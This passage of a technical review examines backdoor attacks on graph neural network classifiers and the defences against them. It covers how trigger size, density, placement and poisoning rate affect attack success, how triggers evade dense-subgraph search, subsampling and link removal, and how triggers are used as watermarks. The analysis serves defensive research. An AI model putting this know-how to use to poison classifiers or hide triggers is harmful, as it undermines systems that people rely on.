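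If the original graphs stay in the training set, the network trains on many host graphs twice, once with the true label and once with the trigger and the target label. Only the trigger then distinguishes the two copies, which should make it easier to learn. Keeping the originals would also help explain why accuracy fell by only 11 points at a stated rate of 30%, because the network would still train on all 45,000 correctly labelled graphs alongside 36,450 poisoned ones.

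The choice of test graphs can also affect the measured success rate. *BadImplant* describes including graphs that already belong to the target class. This would make little difference on CIFAR-10, where success is near 100% either way, but it could greatly inflate the success rate of a weak attack on a dataset with few classes.

"Trigger size" has a second meaning. In GRAPHCLOAK, Liu and colleagues define it as the total number of nodes, edges and node features in the trigger, so a trigger of size 30 may have only five nodes.

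### Network architecture

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on the Twitter dataset with GIN, SAGPool and HGP-SL, which, like SAGPool, discards nodes as it pools. The attack succeeded on 82%, 81% and 84% of the fake accounts, respectively, and accuracy fell by one to three points. These success rates are within sampling error of each other. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similarity to the attack not relying on the network's architecture, which is reasonable for these three networks and this dataset.

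In other experiments, the results differed greatly between networks. The attack worked much better on GIN than on GraphSAGE in the explainability experiments, and Xu and colleagues suggest that GIN learns the trigger better because it has greater power to represent graphs. The table compares the two networks across three sets of experiments. The first two rows use random trigger positions, and the last row is an average over three triggers.

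| Experiment | Dataset | GIN | GraphSAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability | Mutagenicity | 98.24% | 79.73% |
| Explainability | facebook_ct1 | 100% | 64.23% |
| Watermark | NCI1 | 89.41% | 92.57% |
| Watermark | COLLAB | 84.54% | 83.17% |
| Watermark | REDDIT-BINARY | 87.57% | 98.02% |
| *BadImplant* | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 99.80% |

Differences in representational power could explain the first two rows but not the watermark results, where GraphSAGE does better on two of the three datasets. Representational power limits what a network can fit, and GraphSAGE could evidently fit an Erdős–Rényi trigger in molecules, so its low success in the earlier experiments needs another explanation.

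One possible explanation is that GraphSAGE needs a stronger signal than the explainability experiments provided. They used a trigger density of 0.8 and a 5% poisoning rate, while the watermark experiments used a complete subgraph and a 15% rate. Another is the choice of test graphs. The watermark experiments measure success on the same triggered graphs that the network trained on, while the explainability experiments insert the trigger into new host graphs. GraphSAGE may fit the training graphs well and still respond less reliably to a trigger in a new one.

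Node features may matter as well. If GraphSAGE averages the vectors of a node's neighbours, it cannot count them. When the node features are atom types, a carbon atom with two carbon neighbours then looks the same as one with six. GIN sums the vectors, so it can distinguish the two. Adding each node's degree as a feature would give GraphSAGE the missing count without changing its architecture. Running the Mutagenicity attack with and without that feature would show how much of the gap is due to counting.

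Zheng and colleagues found that their full attack was weakest on SAGPool for three of the four datasets, although the difference was tiny on NCI1. The gap was largest on AIDS, at more than 30 points. They attribute SAGPool's results to its pooling step, which may discard some of the trigger's nodes.

Discarding nodes should weaken random triggers too, but the same experiments do not show a consistent effect. With Erdős–Rényi triggers, SAGPool was the most vulnerable of the three networks on PROTEINS and DBLP_v1 and the least vulnerable on AIDS and NCI1. Discarding a node also does not erase its influence, because SAGPool first runs a graph convolution, which passes some of the node's information to neighbours that survive. Training also adjusts the scores that decide which nodes survive, so training on poisoned data could make the network keep the trigger.

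Trigger size might explain why the results on Twitter and AIDS differ. If pooling kept each node independently with a probability of one half, it would discard every node of a four-node trigger in one graph out of 16, but every node of the 13-node Twitter trigger in only one out of 8,192. This is only an illustration, because real pooling is not random. An experiment could test the explanation directly by recording which trigger nodes survive pooling and whether the attack fails more often when they don't.

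The most uniform results come from *BadImplant*, in which every trigger succeeds on more than 99.7% of CIFAR-10 graphs with GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN. The loss of accuracy differs more between networks, at 0.75 points for GCN and 2.79 for GIN. The uniform success is weak evidence that subgraph triggers work on any architecture, because the attached nodes have random features that all four networks receive directly as input.

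### Dataset size

Two of the studies make opposite claims about how dataset size affects attack success. Zheng and colleagues argue that DBLP_v1 resists their attack because it has so many graphs. *BadImplant* attributes its lower success rate on ENZYMES, between 89% and 94%, to the dataset's small number of graphs.

CIFAR-10 is a counterexample to the first claim. Its training set is about three times as large as that of DBLP_v1, yet a stated poisoning rate of 1% is enough for an average success rate of 99.76%. At that rate, each trigger appears in only 405 graphs, compared with about 1,460 on DBLP_v1. The random node features make the CIFAR-10 triggers unusually easy to learn, but attached triggers also succeed almost 99% of the time or more on Reddit-Multi-12k, which has over 9,500 training graphs and no such features.

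The second claim is more plausible. At a fixed poisoning rate, a small dataset contains few poisoned graphs, and on ENZYMES each trigger appears in only about 20. But dataset size alone doesn't determine the attack's success here either. Poisoning about 49 Twitter graphs added 58 points to the attack's success, while poisoning about 166 COLLAB graphs added 23.

These comparisons all change the type of graph along with the number of graphs. Training on random subsets of DBLP_v1, first with the same poisoning rate and then with the same number of poisoned graphs, would separate the two effects. Until someone does this, the structure of the clean graphs and the strength of their own class patterns are at least as likely as the number of graphs to explain why results differ between datasets.

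### Triggers that protect data

GRAPHCLOAK adds a different trigger to the training graphs of each class and keeps the true labels. It provides independent evidence that networks readily learn small inserted subgraphs. The more a network relies on the triggers, the worse it should do on clean test graphs.

On COLLAB, a GCN's accuracy fell from 84.73% to 61.60%, averaged over three runs. As a control, Liu and colleagues made random changes to the graphs within a fixed budget, which lowered accuracy only to 79.23%. On PROTEINS, random changes lowered accuracy by less than three points, while the triggers lowered it from 71.45% to 40.96%. Damage to the graphs therefore cannot account for most of the loss.

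The smaller class makes up 40.4% of PROTEINS, so a model that gave every graph that class's label would score close to the observed 40.96%. The network may have relied on the triggers so completely that it gave every graph the same label when they were absent.

The effect appears with GCN, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE, but no network is consistently the most affected. On IMDB-BINARY, the triggers lower GraphSAGE's accuracy by 23.5 points and GIN's by about six. On MUTAG, which has 188 molecules, they lower GIN's accuracy by 52 points and GraphSAGE's by only six.

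Liu and colleagues also tested whether protected graphs remain useful for another task. They took molecules from the Tox21 toxicity dataset, chose triggers according to one toxicity label, and trained a GCN to predict either that label or a different one. Accuracy fell by 39 points for the label used to choose the triggers and by 9.33 points for the other. The graphs were equally damaged in both cases, so the difference shows how much the association between trigger and label matters.

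The paper's conclusion that the graphs keep their value for other tasks is doubtful for Tox21. The GCN's accuracy on the second task fell from 62.33% to 53%. Guessing would give about 50%, since the two classes are roughly balanced, so the GCN lost most of its advantage over guessing.

These results apply only loosely to an ordinary backdoor. GRAPHCLOAK overwrites node features as well as edges, and it puts a trigger in every training graph. When Liu and colleagues put triggers in only 80% of the IMDB-BINARY training graphs, a GCN's accuracy still fell from 78.33% to 63.17%, nearly as low as the 61.83% with triggers in all of them. But most backdoor attacks leave the great majority of graphs clean, so the network still has to learn the ordinary differences between the classes.

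### Triggers as ownership watermarks

To check whether a model is a copy, Xu and colleagues send it the triggered graphs from their watermarking procedure and measure the share that receive the target label. If the share exceeds a threshold, they conclude that the model is a copy. For DiffPool on COLLAB, the threshold is 47%. Across three networks and three datasets, the watermarked models assigned the target label to between 83% and 98% of the triggered graphs.

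This is strong evidence that networks can learn the triggers, but weaker evidence about how the triggers behave on new host graphs. The clean models in the comparison had also trained on the host graphs, with their true labels, so they were unusually likely to classify them correctly despite the trigger. A clean DiffPool model misclassifies about 23% of unseen NCI1 molecules even without a trigger, compared with 7.6% in the watermark test.

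A second version of the watermark inserts the trigger into randomly generated host graphs instead of real ones. It scores higher, mostly around 95%, and usually lowers clean accuracy by less than a point, compared with about three points for the first version. Xu and colleagues reason that real graphs contain class patterns that compete with the trigger. But every random graph in the training data has the target label, so the network could learn to recognise random graphs and ignore the trigger. Comparing the watermarked model with clean models cannot rule this out, but testing it on random graphs without a trigger would show whether it happened.

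They also tested model theft by training a "student" network to imitate the watermarked model's outputs on half of the ordinary test graphs, none of which contained an inserted trigger. On NCI1 with DiffPool, the student still gave the target label to 92.99% of triggered graphs. Perhaps the watermarked model's response to dense clusters also affects its outputs on clean graphs. But a six-node complete subgraph in a molecule is unlike anything in the student's training data, and a network may give such a graph almost any label. A student trained to imitate a clean model would be the natural control.

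Another of their tests shows how misleading a success rate can be without a control. They set 90% of a GIN's parameters to zero, which reduced its accuracy on NCI1 to 50.47%, roughly chance level. It still gave the target label to 89.54% of the triggered random graphs. A DiffPool model treated the same way had 50.66% accuracy but gave the target label to only 7.58% of triggered real molecules. The two rates may reflect little more than which label each model produced by default.

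In the watermark experiments, Xu and colleagues varied the trigger density on COLLAB and found that success fell as density rose from 0.2 to 0.5, then increased again. The COLLAB graphs have an average density of 0.51, so one would expect a dip near 0.5 if networks respond to changes in node degree. The earlier density sweep on Twitter showed no such dip. On NCI1 and REDDIT-BINARY, whose graphs are much sparser, success rose slightly with density throughout. Each result averages ten runs, so the dip is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training.

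Later work has treated this kind of watermark as a baseline. *FedGMark* (2024), which studies models that several parties train together, describes the standard procedure as inserting a random subgraph and assigning a different label. *WGLE* (2025) avoids planting a backdoor. Its "trigger graph" is a whole graph that the owner uses to query a suspected copy, so its results do not apply directly to inserted subgraphs.

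### Evidence from deployed systems

In all of these experiments, the researchers poisoned the data themselves. None of the studies documents an attack on a deployed graph classifier. The scenario in which malicious users submit poisoned graphs to a crowdsourced dataset is an assumption of the threat model.

Several experiments also give the attacker powers that would be hard to obtain in practice. On Twitter, replacement changes about 38 links among 13 randomly chosen accounts. A fraudster who controls a network of fake followers could arrange some of these changes, but could not change links between strangers. On Bitcoin, an attacker cannot add or remove payments between transactions that the blockchain has already recorded, so they would have to plan the trigger before making the transactions. The CIFAR-10 graphs are converted from images, and an image that would produce the extra nodes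 *BadImplant* attaches may not exist, so an attacker would need access to the graph after the conversion.

The classifiers are also not ready for practical use. The clean GIN models of Zhang and colleagues classify about 71% of Twitter graphs and 73% of Bitcoin graphs correctly, on test sets where guessing would get about 50%. A real fraud detector would probably need to be more accurate and would use information besides the graph. The experiments do not show whether these differences would make a backdoor harder to plant or only make its effect easier to measure.

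## Tests of triggers against detection, edge removal and smoothing

Larger and denser triggers usually succeed more often, but they change more of the graph, so a defender might find or remove them more easily. Several attack papers test whether a defender can find or remove their triggers, and two defence papers vary the trigger's size or position.

### Searching for dense subgraphs

Zhang and colleagues searched for dense clusters in graphs containing a trigger with the default density of 0.8. They gave the search program the trigger's exact size, which a real defender would not know. The cluster it returned matched the trigger in 13% of triggered graphs on Bitcoin, 5% on Twitter and 2% on COLLAB.

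A rough calculation suggests that the search fails on Twitter because the densest 13-node set is almost never the trigger. If the edges of an average Twitter graph were placed at random, several million of its 13-node sets would have at least 62 edges, the number in the trigger, and some would have 70. An average Bitcoin graph already contains about ten triangles, so even if the trigger is a triangle, a search that returns a triangle at random would find the trigger only about one time in eleven.

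The same search would probably detect triggers much more often in molecules. No atom in Mutagenicity has more than four neighbours, so seven atoms can have at most 14 bonds among them, but a seven-node trigger of density 0.8 has about 17 edges. The low detection rates come from datasets with average densities between 0.34 and 0.52, so they are weak evidence about sparse graphs.

Zhang and colleagues also deleted the edges of the densest cluster in each graph before classifying it. The table compares results with and without this defence at the same settings.

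| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, no defence | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| Attack success after deletion | 71% | 77% | 74% |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Clean accuracy after deletion | 53% | 58% | 59% |

The defence lowers clean accuracy by 11 to 17 points and attack success by at most seven. It is unclear how much of the remaining success comes from the backdoor. With the defence, the classifier is barely better than guessing on Bitcoin, which by itself raises the success rate.

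Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker still worried about such a search could use a trigger sparser than the host graphs. Judging by their tests of different trigger densities, this would make the attack somewhat less successful.

### Voting over random subsamples

Randomized subsampling does not try to find the trigger. It classifies many thinned-out copies of a graph and takes a vote, in the hope that most copies contain too little of the trigger to matter. For a graph with $n$ nodes, Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows:

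1. List all $s = n(n-1)/2$ node pairs and note which ones have an edge.
2. Draw 10% of the pairs at random, rounding up to a whole number $z$. Keep these pairs as they are, delete any edges at the other pairs, and recalculate the node degrees.
3. Classify the resulting copy, and repeat until there are 100 classified copies.
4. Give the original graph the label that most copies received.

For an average Twitter graph, each copy keeps 196 of the 1,953 node pairs and about a tenth of the edges, or 102.

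A GIN trained on full graphs performs poorly on such thin ones, with a clean accuracy of 48% under the vote. The backdoored version gives the target label to 97% of triggered graphs. Zhang and colleagues therefore thin the training graphs in the same way, drawing new pairs each time a graph is used. This brings clean accuracy back to 71%, the same as for an ordinary GIN on full graphs. The Twitter classifier evidently needs little of a graph's detail and may depend mostly on a coarse property such as overall density.

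The vote comes with a guarantee, called a certificate, for sufficiently small triggers. Let $p_l$ be the probability that a random copy receives the winning label $l$, and suppose that the trigger changes $R$ node pairs. A copy that keeps none of those pairs looks the same with or without the trigger. The probability of drawing such a copy is

$$\binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}$$

In the worst case, every other copy switches to a different label. Then $p_l$ falls by at most 1 minus this probability, and label $l$ still wins if the result is above one half. Rearranging gives the condition that Zhang and colleagues use:

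$$\binom{s-R}{z} > (1.5 - \underline{p_l})\binom{s}{z}$$

Here $\underline{p_l}$ is a lower bound on $p_l$ that the defender estimates from the votes. A trigger with $T$ nodes can change at most $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, so the defender sets $R$ to that number. The largest $T$ that satisfies the condition is the certified trigger size. The guarantee covers every trigger up to that size, whatever its density, shape or position, because $R$ allows for changes to all the trigger's pairs. It also holds for a backdoored classifier, since it does not depend on how the classifier was trained.

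### How small the certified triggers are

The figures in this part are calculated from the formula and are not experimental results. The example uses a graph of 63 nodes, 100 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%, and assumes that all 100 copies receive the same label, which is the best case for the defender.

The lower bound is then the value of $p$ at which a unanimous vote has probability 0.001. Solving $p^{100} = 0.001$ gives $p = 0.933$, so the chance that a copy contains none of the changed pairs must exceed $1.5 - 0.933 = 0.567$.

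| Trigger nodes | Node pairs | Chance that a copy keeps none of them | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.900 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.728 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.530 | No |
| 13 | 78 | 0.0002 | No |

Even a unanimous vote certifies a trigger of at most three nodes, and the attack on Twitter uses 13. Classifying more copies would raise the limit to at most four nodes, because even with an unlimited number of copies, $\underline{p_l}$ could only reach 1 and the required chance would only fall to 0.5.

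Larger graphs don't help the defender either. The defender keeps a fixed 10% of the pairs, so the chance of missing six particular pairs is close to $0.9^6 = 0.53$ regardless of graph size. If the attacker sets the trigger size as a percentage of the average graph size, datasets with larger graphs also get larger triggers.

The defender could instead keep fewer pairs. Certifying a 13-node trigger in a 63-node graph would mean keeping at most 13 of the 1,953 pairs, or about seven edges. All 100 copies would still have to agree, and a classifier probably could not reliably recognise a fake account from so few edges.

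Bitcoin is a partial exception because its default trigger has only three nodes. In a 12-node graph, a copy keeps seven of the 66 node pairs and contains none of the three trigger pairs 71% of the time. The certificate can therefore cover the whole trigger if the vote is lopsided enough, although each copy has only two or three edges.

The certified sizes that Zhang and colleagues measured on Twitter agree with this calculation. For every test graph, the certified size was below 10% of the average number of nodes, or at most six nodes.

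### The measured effect of subsampling

A defence can work in practice on triggers that it cannot certify. With the 20% trigger on Twitter, Zhang and colleagues report that subsampling lowers attack success by 0.39 and accuracy by only 0.02. The success rate without the defence is 0.82, so it should fall to 0.43, but their table for what seems to be the same setting gives 0.35. Either way, subsampling stops about half of the attacks. With the 30% trigger, it lowers attack success by less than 0.01.

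They attribute the failure at 30% to the small certified sizes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the defence works against the 20% trigger, which is also far above the certified size. Insertion changes about 38 pairs. An average copy contains nearly four of them, and only about 2% of copies contain none, so the defence can't depend on copies free of the trigger. A few scattered pieces of the trigger must often be too weak a signal to change the classifier's prediction.

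The 30% trigger changes about 83 pairs, so about eight end up in each copy. That is only twice as many, but voting amplifies small differences. If 40% of a graph's possible copies would receive the target label, that label wins a vote of 100 copies about 2% of the time, but at 60% it wins about 97% of the time. A moderately larger trigger could therefore make a useful defence useless. Checking whether this happened would require the vote counts for individual graphs, but Zhang and colleagues report only the final labels.

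Keeping more pairs per copy raises both clean accuracy and attack success, but using more than ten copies barely changes either.

### Removing links

Zheng and colleagues tested their motif attack against a defence that deletes suspicious links. Before classifying a test graph, the defender computes the Jaccard index, a measure of similarity, for each pair of linked nodes and removes the 10% of links with the lowest scores. The method comes from work on adversarial examples and assumes that malicious links join dissimilar nodes.

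Attack success fell by only 4.17% on average. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which it fell from 99.72% to 97.68%. They say this example uses GIN on the AIDS dataset, but 99.72% matches their main result for NCI1.

They explain this with the finding that similar motifs can activate each other's backdoors, so a trigger that loses an edge may still work. For example, a complete subgraph of four nodes that loses one edge becomes a ring with a diagonal, which they place in the same series.

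This may happen, but the result could occur without it. If the defender removed 10% of edges at random, a six-edge trigger would remain intact about half the time.

The rule may also remove the wrong links. Zheng and colleagues do not specify whether they compare the nodes' neighbours or their features. If they compare neighbours, every link in a clean NCI1 molecule scores zero, because these molecules contain no triangles and two linked atoms therefore never share a neighbour. In a complete four-node trigger, each linked pair shares the other two trigger nodes and scores above zero, so the defender would delete links from the molecule and leave the trigger intact. Comparing atom types would be little better, because trigger links are not especially likely to join dissimilar atoms. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the attack can withstand link removal in general.

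Removing the edges that the classifier depends on is much more effective. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, Jiang and Li (2022) use an explainer to flag graphs whose predictions depend unusually strongly on a few edges, and delete those edges. On MUTAG, with a trigger size of 20% and a density of 0.8, attack success fell from 0.77 to 0.05. On AIDS, the defence lowered accuracy on clean graphs by 0.04.

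The MUTAG figures need some caution because the dataset has only 188 molecules, so the test set must be small. Deleting the most influential edges of a small molecule could also push the prediction towards the non-target class even if the trigger survived. Accuracy on clean graphs is a poor check on this because the defence leaves most of them unchanged. Applying the same deletions to clean graphs of the target class would show how often the deletions alone flip the predicted label.

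When a trigger is large, the model's reliance on it is spread over many edges, so no single edge stands out and the defender has to delete more of them. Jiang and Li use the unevenness of the explainer's scores to estimate how many to delete. Most of the triggered graphs that this defence missed were sparse. In a graph with few edges, every edge matters to the prediction, so the trigger's edges are hard to single out.

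### Noise and fine-pruning on attached triggers

*BadImplant* tests its three attached triggers against smoothing and fine-pruning. Its smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the node features, leaves the edges unchanged, and takes a majority vote over 100 noisy copies. The certificate for subsampling does not apply to this form of smoothing, although *BadImplant* calls both defences certified. Fine-pruning retrains the backdoored model on a small set of clean graphs (5–10% of the dataset) and then removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data.

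The table gives the average success of the three triggers and the clean accuracy. The figures under each defence are approximate and show how far success had fallen when accuracy reached the level listed.

| Dataset | No defence: success / accuracy | Noise: success / accuracy | Fine-pruning: success / accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.9% / 90.5% | Over 90% / 60% | Over 90% / under 40% |
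| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% / 51.8% | 80% / half the original | Over 80% / 38% |
| ENZYMES | 92.1% / 55.8% | 80% / 35% | Over 80% / under 35% |
| Reddit-Multi-12k | 99.0% / 49.1% | 99% / no drop | Over 80% / half the original |
| Reddit-Multi-5k | 98.2% / 56.3% | 99% / less than 5% lower | Over 80% / half the original |

On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ENZYMES, both defences damage the classifier long before they remove the backdoor. If the damaged classifier were simply favouring one label, average success over the three triggers would be only about a third, so such a bias cannot explain these results.

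The noise test on the Reddit threads is less informative. Degree, the only node feature there, averages 2.3 in a Reddit-Multi-12k thread and nearly eight in an attached trigger, while the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.8. Unless *BadImplant* rescales the degrees first, the noise is too small to hide this difference. The nearly unchanged accuracy also suggests that the noise was too weak to test the trigger.

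Retraining before pruning may have made fine-pruning look worse than it is, because the network could not then recover any of the accuracy it lost to pruning. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who introduced the method for image classifiers in 2018, prune first and retrain afterwards to allow that recovery.

Neither test shows how trigger size or density affects a defence, because *BadImplant* uses one size and one density for each dataset. The CIFAR-10 triggers may also survive the noise test easily. The model can recognise them by their random features, and independent noise on about 24 nodes would largely average out when the readout combines the nodes.

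### Whether unimportant nodes hide a trigger

Xu and colleagues prefer to place the trigger on the least important nodes, partly to conceal it. They argue that a randomly placed trigger will probably overlap a subgraph that matters to the prediction, and that the defender will notice. They did not test this against any detector.

The argument is also questionable because the attacker ranks the nodes with a clean model, while a defender would inspect the backdoored one. If the backdoor works, the trigger strongly influences that model's prediction wherever the attacker places it, so an explainer may highlight nodes that were unimportant in the clean model.

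Downer and colleagues measured how trigger placement affects detection, using a detector that combines seven statistics, six of them from GNNExplainer's output. At its best setting, the detector classified 81.4% of graphs correctly when triggers were at random nodes and 79.5% when they were at the least important ones. At a setting where it flagged almost nothing, it was right only slightly more than half the time, so about half of the graphs seem to have carried triggers, and guessing would score about 50%.

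Results differ between datasets in ways the averages do not show. The table shows the best F1 score on four of the datasets. This score is high when the detector flags most triggered graphs and few clean ones. A detector that flagged every graph would get about 0.65 overall.

| Dataset | Random nodes | Least important nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUTAG | 0.911 | 0.817 |
| PROTEINS | 0.908 | 0.798 |
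| AIDS | 0.815 | 0.826 |
| DBLP | 0.756 | 0.784 |

Triggers placed at the least important nodes were harder to detect on MUTAG and PROTEINS and slightly easier to detect on AIDS and DBLP. They were also slightly easier to detect on IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI, two datasets of film actors, but position can hardly have mattered there. The triggers had 26 to 36 nodes, while the average graph has only 20 nodes in IMDB-BINARY and 13 in IMDB-MULTI, so in most cases the graph was too small to allow a choice of position.

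The two groups of attacks being compared are also not closely matched. There are 544 attacks at random nodes and 159 at the least important ones, with various architectures and trigger sizes. In a separate summary, attacks at the least important nodes succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 66% for those at random nodes. Downer and colleagues find that stronger attacks tend to be easier to detect, so if the attacks were equally strong, triggers at the least important nodes might be somewhat better hidden than the detection scores suggest. Xu and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for some datasets but unproven.

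Trigger size has a clearer effect. Downer and colleagues varied random triggers from 2 to 12 nodes on most datasets, and detection generally improved as the triggers grew. Motif triggers of three or four nodes were the hardest to detect, with a best average accuracy of 70.3%, but only 26 attacks used them, and they also differ from random triggers in shape. Small triggers can also be too weak to change predictions. On the dense IMDB graphs, the motifs had so little influence that Downer and colleagues left those datasets out of the motif results.

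Density is the least studied of the three. Downer and colleagues used random triggers with densities of 1%, 50% and 100% but did not report detection separately for each density. Jiang and Li found that their defence lowered attack success considerably at every density they tested, but success after deletion also depends on how much damage the deletion does. Repeating the dense-subgraph search at a range of trigger densities, on both Twitter and a molecular dataset, would show how sparse an attacker must make a trigger to hide it and how much this lowers attack success.
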